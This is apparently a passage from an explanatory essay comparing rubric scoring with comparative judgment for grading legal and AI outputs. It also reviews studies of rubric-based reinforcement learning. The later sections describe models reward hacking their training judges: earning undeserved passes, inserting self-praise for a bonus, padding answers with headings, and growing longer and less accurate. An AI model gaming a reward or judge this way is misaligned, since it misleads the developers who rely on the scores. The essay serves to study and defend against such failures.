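The main objection to judging by criteria is that nobody can list everything that makes a piece of work good. Yang and colleagues attribute a version of this objection to Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), among others. In this version, experienced markers recognise qualities that they find hard to specify in advance. In notes for a talk, Sadler argues that criteria fixed beforehand have weak theoretical support and often lead to unsound judgments. He describes an alternative in which markers judge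 the whole first and then work out their reasons.

Pollitt (2012) is a prominent defence of comparative judgment, in which a marker only says which of two pieces of work is better. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at giving one thing a value. Researchers turn the choices into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each piece of work a strength:

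P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If A has a strength of 1 and B a strength of 0, A should win about 73% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices.

### Thirty legal tasks

Yang and colleagues tested rubrics against comparative judgment with 51 lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience. The 30 tasks come from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, and include drafting a closing checklist and finding weaknesses in a motion. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

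The researchers needed outputs whose quality they knew without measuring it by either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 do each task at three levels, changing only the part of the prompt that set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level.

For each task, a lawyer received three outputs, one from each level. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs without ties, and switched methods after each completed task. GPT-5.4 then evaluated the same outputs.

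| Measure | Lawyers, comparison | Lawyers, rubric | GPT-5.4, comparison | GPT-5.4, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.421 | −0.250 |
| Single judgments matching the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| Median minutes per evaluation | 1.92 | 4.73 | – | – |

The lawyers' correlations were 0.908 with comparison and 0.150 with rubrics, where 1 means a perfect order and guessing averages zero. These figures pool all the lawyers' judgments on each task, so they don't show how well either method works for a single judgment. On single judgments, the two methods differ by 12.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 18.6.

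Pooling the lawyers' judgments accounts for the contrast. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer has a 66.9% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. The pooled comparisons actually put 83–97% of pairs of levels in the intended order, while the pooled rubric scores put 53–60% in that order.

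The lawyers' mistakes look nearly independent. A single lawyer was right 66.9% of the time, so two lawyers whose mistakes were independent would agree 0.669² + 0.331², or 55.7%, of the time. Two lawyers comparing the same levels on the same task agreed 55.3% of the time.

The time saved by comparing outputs in pairs also depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs make three pairs, so both methods need three evaluations. Six outputs make 15 pairs, which would take about 29 minutes to compare at the median speed, while scoring six outputs with the rubric would take about 28 minutes. For larger sets, comparison saves time only if researchers skip many pairs.

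### Were the "excellent" outputs better?

The intended order comes from an instruction in a prompt, and a model told to do excellent work may not do it. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and found the variation realistic. GPT-5.4 also compared outputs from neighbouring levels, and preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" to "intermediate" in 67. The researchers had tried other ways of varying quality, some with agreement of up to 90%, but did not want the comparisons to be trivial.

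Wrong labels would not necessarily favour comparison. Suppose the output at the higher level is truly better in 80% of pairs, and a judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the mislabelled pairs. A judge who is right about true quality with probability b then matches the labels with probability:

0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)

The lawyers' 66.9% would mean that they judged 78% of pairs correctly, and their 54.2% with the rubric would mean 57%. The true gap would be 21 percentage points instead of 12.7.

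That reasoning fails if the labels and the comparisons share a bias, and a bias toward longer outputs is likely. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the higher-level output was also longer, so always picking the longer output would have matched the intended order more often than any lawyer or model in the study did.

Yang and colleagues therefore kept the excellent output and regenerated the other one to be longer by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 such pairs. They chose the excellent output in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% of the original pairs.

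The researchers split the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q. They assumed that reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the original advantage is associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from about 44% to 94%. With lengths balanced, the lawyers would choose the excellent output about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. But those figures come from different sets of pairs, and the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with reversed lengths.

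This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and the regenerated outputs may have gained useful analysis along with words. The results by experience are a further reason for doubt, though. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience matched the intended order in 74.3% of comparisons, while those with 20 or more matched it in only 55.7%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be chance. If it isn't, either the most experienced lawyers are worse at comparing legal work or they disagree that the "excellent" outputs are better.

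### Why the rubrics did badly

Yang and colleagues checked 84 items from five of the rubrics and matched 80% of them to one of the six qualities in the prompts, mostly completeness. The rubrics were therefore relevant, but they may have failed because they gave few points for depth, judgment or nuance.

The lawyers' scores on individual criteria fit this explanation. Excellent and intermediate outputs got equal points on the same criterion 75.4% of the time. The excellent output got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. On a rubric with 20 such criteria, it would do better on about 2.8 and worse on about 2.1, so a few mistaken verdicts could erase its lead. Evidently, an output written to be "intermediate" can still mention most of what a rubric lists.

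GPT-5.4's rubric scores have a different problem. The table gives its average points at each level.

| Level | Points earned | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | −1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | −2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | −3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent outputs earn the most points but then lose points to penalties for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. GPT-5.4's average scores put excellent above intermediate on 37% of tasks with the penalties and 83% without them. Removing the penalties made little difference for the lawyers. Longer outputs contain more statements, so they give a judge more chances to find real faults and to flag faults that aren't there. If most of the faults GPT-5.4 found are real, its scores were right to differ from the intended order.

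### Two changes at once

Lawyers in the experiment either compare two outputs side by side, judging each as a whole, or score one output at a time on separate rubric criteria. The experiment therefore changes two things at once. It doesn't test scoring a single output as a whole or comparing two outputs on separate criteria.

| | One output at a time | Two outputs side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole output** | not tested | comparative judgment |
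| **Separate criteria** | rubric scoring | not tested |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate two explanations for the lawyers' advantage. If lawyers compared outputs on each criterion and did as well as when they compared them overall, the advantage would come from seeing the outputs together. If they gave each output one overall score and still beat the rubric, it would come from judging the whole.

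Comparison often helps when different people score different work, because it removes the effect of some markers being stricter than others. That can't explain much of the result here. Each lawyer scored all three levels of a task, so being equally strict with all three wouldn't change their order.

In the older experiments by Arkes and his co-authors, people rated one thing at a time under both methods, so the format stayed the same, and separate criteria did at least somewhat better. Those results don't contradict the legal ones, because the 2010 participants rated a few known characteristics of each college, while the lawyers read long documents that may have merits the rubric doesn't cover.

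### What carries over to language models

All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested did better when comparing outputs than when scoring them with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89.0% of pairs by comparison but only 46.5% with the rubric. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 82.0% and 53.3%. So the pattern isn't limited to people, but the models judged the same outputs, so length is a confound here too. A Claude model also wrote the outputs, and Claude judges might recognise how a Claude model writes when told to be excellent.

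On this test, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini matched the intended order in 70.2% of comparisons, compared with 59.9% for the larger GPT-5.4. But the smaller model's choices were much easier to predict from surface features such as word count and the number of headings. An overseer who chose a judge by its score on these labels might choose the one most influenced by length.

Pooling judgments will probably help less with language models than it did with the lawyers. The gain depends on judges making different mistakes, as the lawyers did, and earlier experiments found that nine language models could be equivalent to only about two independent judges.

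Formulas keep their advantage under some conditions. A formula learned from people's ratings worked well in *LLM-Rubric*, but the weights the RAND researchers fitted to synthetic examples did not. Dawes's results suggest that equal weights might have done about as well as fitted ones, but only for criteria the judge can assess and that either always count for an output or always count against it.

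Comparison also has a limit for oversight, because it ranks outputs without showing whether any of them is good enough. If two memos both recommend the losing refinancing, a judge can correctly prefer the better-argued one, but following it would still lose the firm 900.

These studies mainly tested people who knew the field. The formula for predicting survival worked because Einhorn's doctors could read a biopsy, and it would have been useless with features recorded by someone who couldn't. Research on experts therefore supports combining a capable judge's ratings by formula instead of leaving that step to the judge, but it gives little reason to think that a weak judge can provide useful ratings.

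## Do the checks still work when a model is trained to pass them?

The lawyers and doctors in those studies judged work that nobody had tailored to win their approval. But developers often use a rubric judge's verdicts to train the model whose outputs it grades. A judge that is accurate on ordinary outputs must then grade outputs from a model that is learning what the judge will pass.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the usual way to turn verdicts into a reward, which is to use the weighted share of criteria that the judge passes. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, 16 in their experiments, and training compares each response with the rest of its group:

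advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose three loan memos earn 0.6 and a fourth earns 0.8 because the judge wrongly passed one criterion. The group average is 0.65, so the model learns to write more like the fourth memo.

### How selection favours the judge's mistakes

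Suppose a model writes 16 outputs that each truly meet 10 of a rubric's 20 criteria. The judge is right on 90% of verdicts, and its mistakes are independent. An ordinary output then gets one wrong pass and one wrong fail on average, so its average score is correct. The output with the highest score is different:

| Outputs to choose from | True score | Average top score | Wrong passes in the winner | Wrong fails in the winner |
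|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 11.3 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 10 | 12.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

The winner of 16 is no better than the others, but the judge wrongly passes 26% of its unmet criteria instead of 10%.

Real outputs differ in quality, so selection also finds better ones. If true scores have variance q² and the judge's errors have variance s², the share of the winner's lead that comes from error is roughly:

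s² / (q² + s²)

Here s² is 1.8. If q², the variance of the true scores, were also 1.8, half of the winner's lead would be error. That share grows if training makes the model's outputs more alike in quality, because q² shrinks.

The judge's random mistakes do limited harm in training because no way of writing reliably triggers them. A systematic mistake is more dangerous. If the judge passes any memo that mentions a break-even point, even a wrong one, the model can learn to mention one every time.

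### Where training on rubrics has helped

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Stronger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In the main baseline, the same judge scored responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

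GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, using physicians' criteria, so any grading mistakes the model had learned to exploit could have raised that score too. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of real improvement.

In another test, the model was trained on some HealthBench prompts and tested on others. It scored 23.9% after training without a rubric, 31.7% when the judge compared responses with a reference answer, and 35.9% with rubrics based on reference answers. The reference answer alone provided about two-thirds of the gain. In the best rubric method, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall rating, which worked better than adding up separate verdicts. The results therefore support using rubrics more than they support checking each criterion separately.

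*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a gentler form of training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored them on each item of a checklist, with code helping to check items such as required keywords. Training then made the 7B model more likely to produce the higher-scoring response. All the responses were written before training began, so the model couldn't try new tricks during training and be rewarded for them.

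They compared this against the same judge without a checklist and against Skywork, a reward model (a model trained to score responses as people would). Higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
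| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

These benchmarks rely wholly or largely on language-model judges. A fifth, IFEval, uses code to check responses, and checklist training raised the average score on it from 77.3 to 78.6. Checklist training was the only method that improved scores on all five benchmarks.

Yet Skywork was better at choosing between existing responses. On a standard test, it chose correctly in 89.9% of difficult chat pairs, compared with 80.7% for the checklist. A judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs evidently does not reliably predict how useful it will be in training.

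### When the judge passes criteria that aren't met

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same responses against the same criteria, but had no influence on training.

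At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass. They measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New passes that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
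| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The middle column covers all verdicts and the last covers only new passes, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the judge got worse. But a judge that agreed with the panel on 83% of ordinary verdicts ended up giving new passes that were mostly undeserved. Training models with 14 and 32 billion parameters produced the same pattern. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge and GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench, the medical model's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

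The judge wrongly passed responses in three ways, in similar numbers. It accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, credited something the response never stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of the three kinds was nearly the same for both. Splitting criteria with several parts might prevent many of the mistakes where the response met only part of a criterion.

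The panel is an imperfect standard and may have missed some wrong passes, because its members' macro-F1 against human experts was about 0.80 and judges from different companies often make the same errors.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between GPT-4o-mini, whose scores were used to train the model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which only checked it. On difficult HealthBench prompts, GPT-4o-mini's score for Qwen3-8B climbed to 72%, while Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% and then declined. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak. If Sonnet were just stricter, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. GPT-4o-mini wrongly failed at most 3.1% of criteria, so nearly all its mistakes were wrong passes, as in the calculation above. Late in training, the model's responses were largely repeated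 headings and placeholder lists.

Both studies infer the judge's mistakes from disagreement with stronger models. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced the mistakes deliberately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each response on the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success.

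Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, while its rubric score stalled or fell. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The exploits emerged between steps 68 and 478, and sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. A short trial run could therefore miss an exploit that would ruin a longer run.

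### When the criteria are met and the answer is worse

A model can also earn its passes honestly while its answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the medical model trained by GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. Judging by the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Judging without the rubric, it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The average scores without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, changed as follows:

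| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something and only about 9% for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also grew longer and contained more false claims. A rubric for the loan memo can list the figures that should appear, but not every false or irrelevant sentence a model might add.

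However, the prompt for the comparison without the rubric favored the original model. It asked for a separate conciseness score and told the judges to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response, which comes close to describing the trained model's fault. Judges given a different prompt, or physicians, might have preferred the original model less often.

HealthBench can miss this kind of decline because about three-quarters of its own scoring weight rewards responses for what they include. The HealthBench score of the model trained by GPT-OSS-120B rose and then held steady, even though the panel preferred the original model's responses when it judged without a rubric. The HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues report could hide the same problem.

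### Defences and their measured effects

Using a stronger training judge has the clearest benefit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it reduced wrong passes and cut the fall in overall quality from about 2.3 points to 1 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter model it was judging. A developer who needs a weak judge to oversee a stronger model doesn't have this option.

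Yang and colleagues kept the weak judge but changed the reward. Their method ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies only one criterion gets no reward when that criterion is ignored. All responses to a prompt are judged on the same criteria at that step, so the comparison is fair. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the average score Sonnet gave Qwen3-8B late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

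When criteria were randomly ignored, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all were used. Ignoring similar criteria together helped more, because a near-duplicate of an ignored criterion could no longer reward the same trick. Ignoring 60% of criteria did slightly worse than using them all, and so did giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses. Each condition had only one run. Randomly ignoring criteria should help less against a trick that improves every verdict, such as a confident tone.

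A developer can also stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the model is learning to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's rubric score peaked. Using the gap to decide when to stop requires no outside judge, but because it follows the rubric score, it can't be relied on to show when meeting the rubric makes the answers worse.

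The evidence for penalties is weaker. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria aimed at common mistakes, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a model writing such criteria has trouble predicting which mistakes matter. Viswanathan and colleagues saw early models sometimes write an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context. This resembles adding a holistic score, but they didn't measure its effect separately. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest targeted penalties and criteria that change during training, but tested neither.

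For the most capable models, a developer may have no stronger judge to catch the training judge's mistakes. A panel of similar models could make the same mistakes, and even experts may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Experts can still catch simpler exploits if they check the trained model's highest-scoring outputs. Testing the judge only on outputs from before training would miss the mistakes the model learned to exploit during training.
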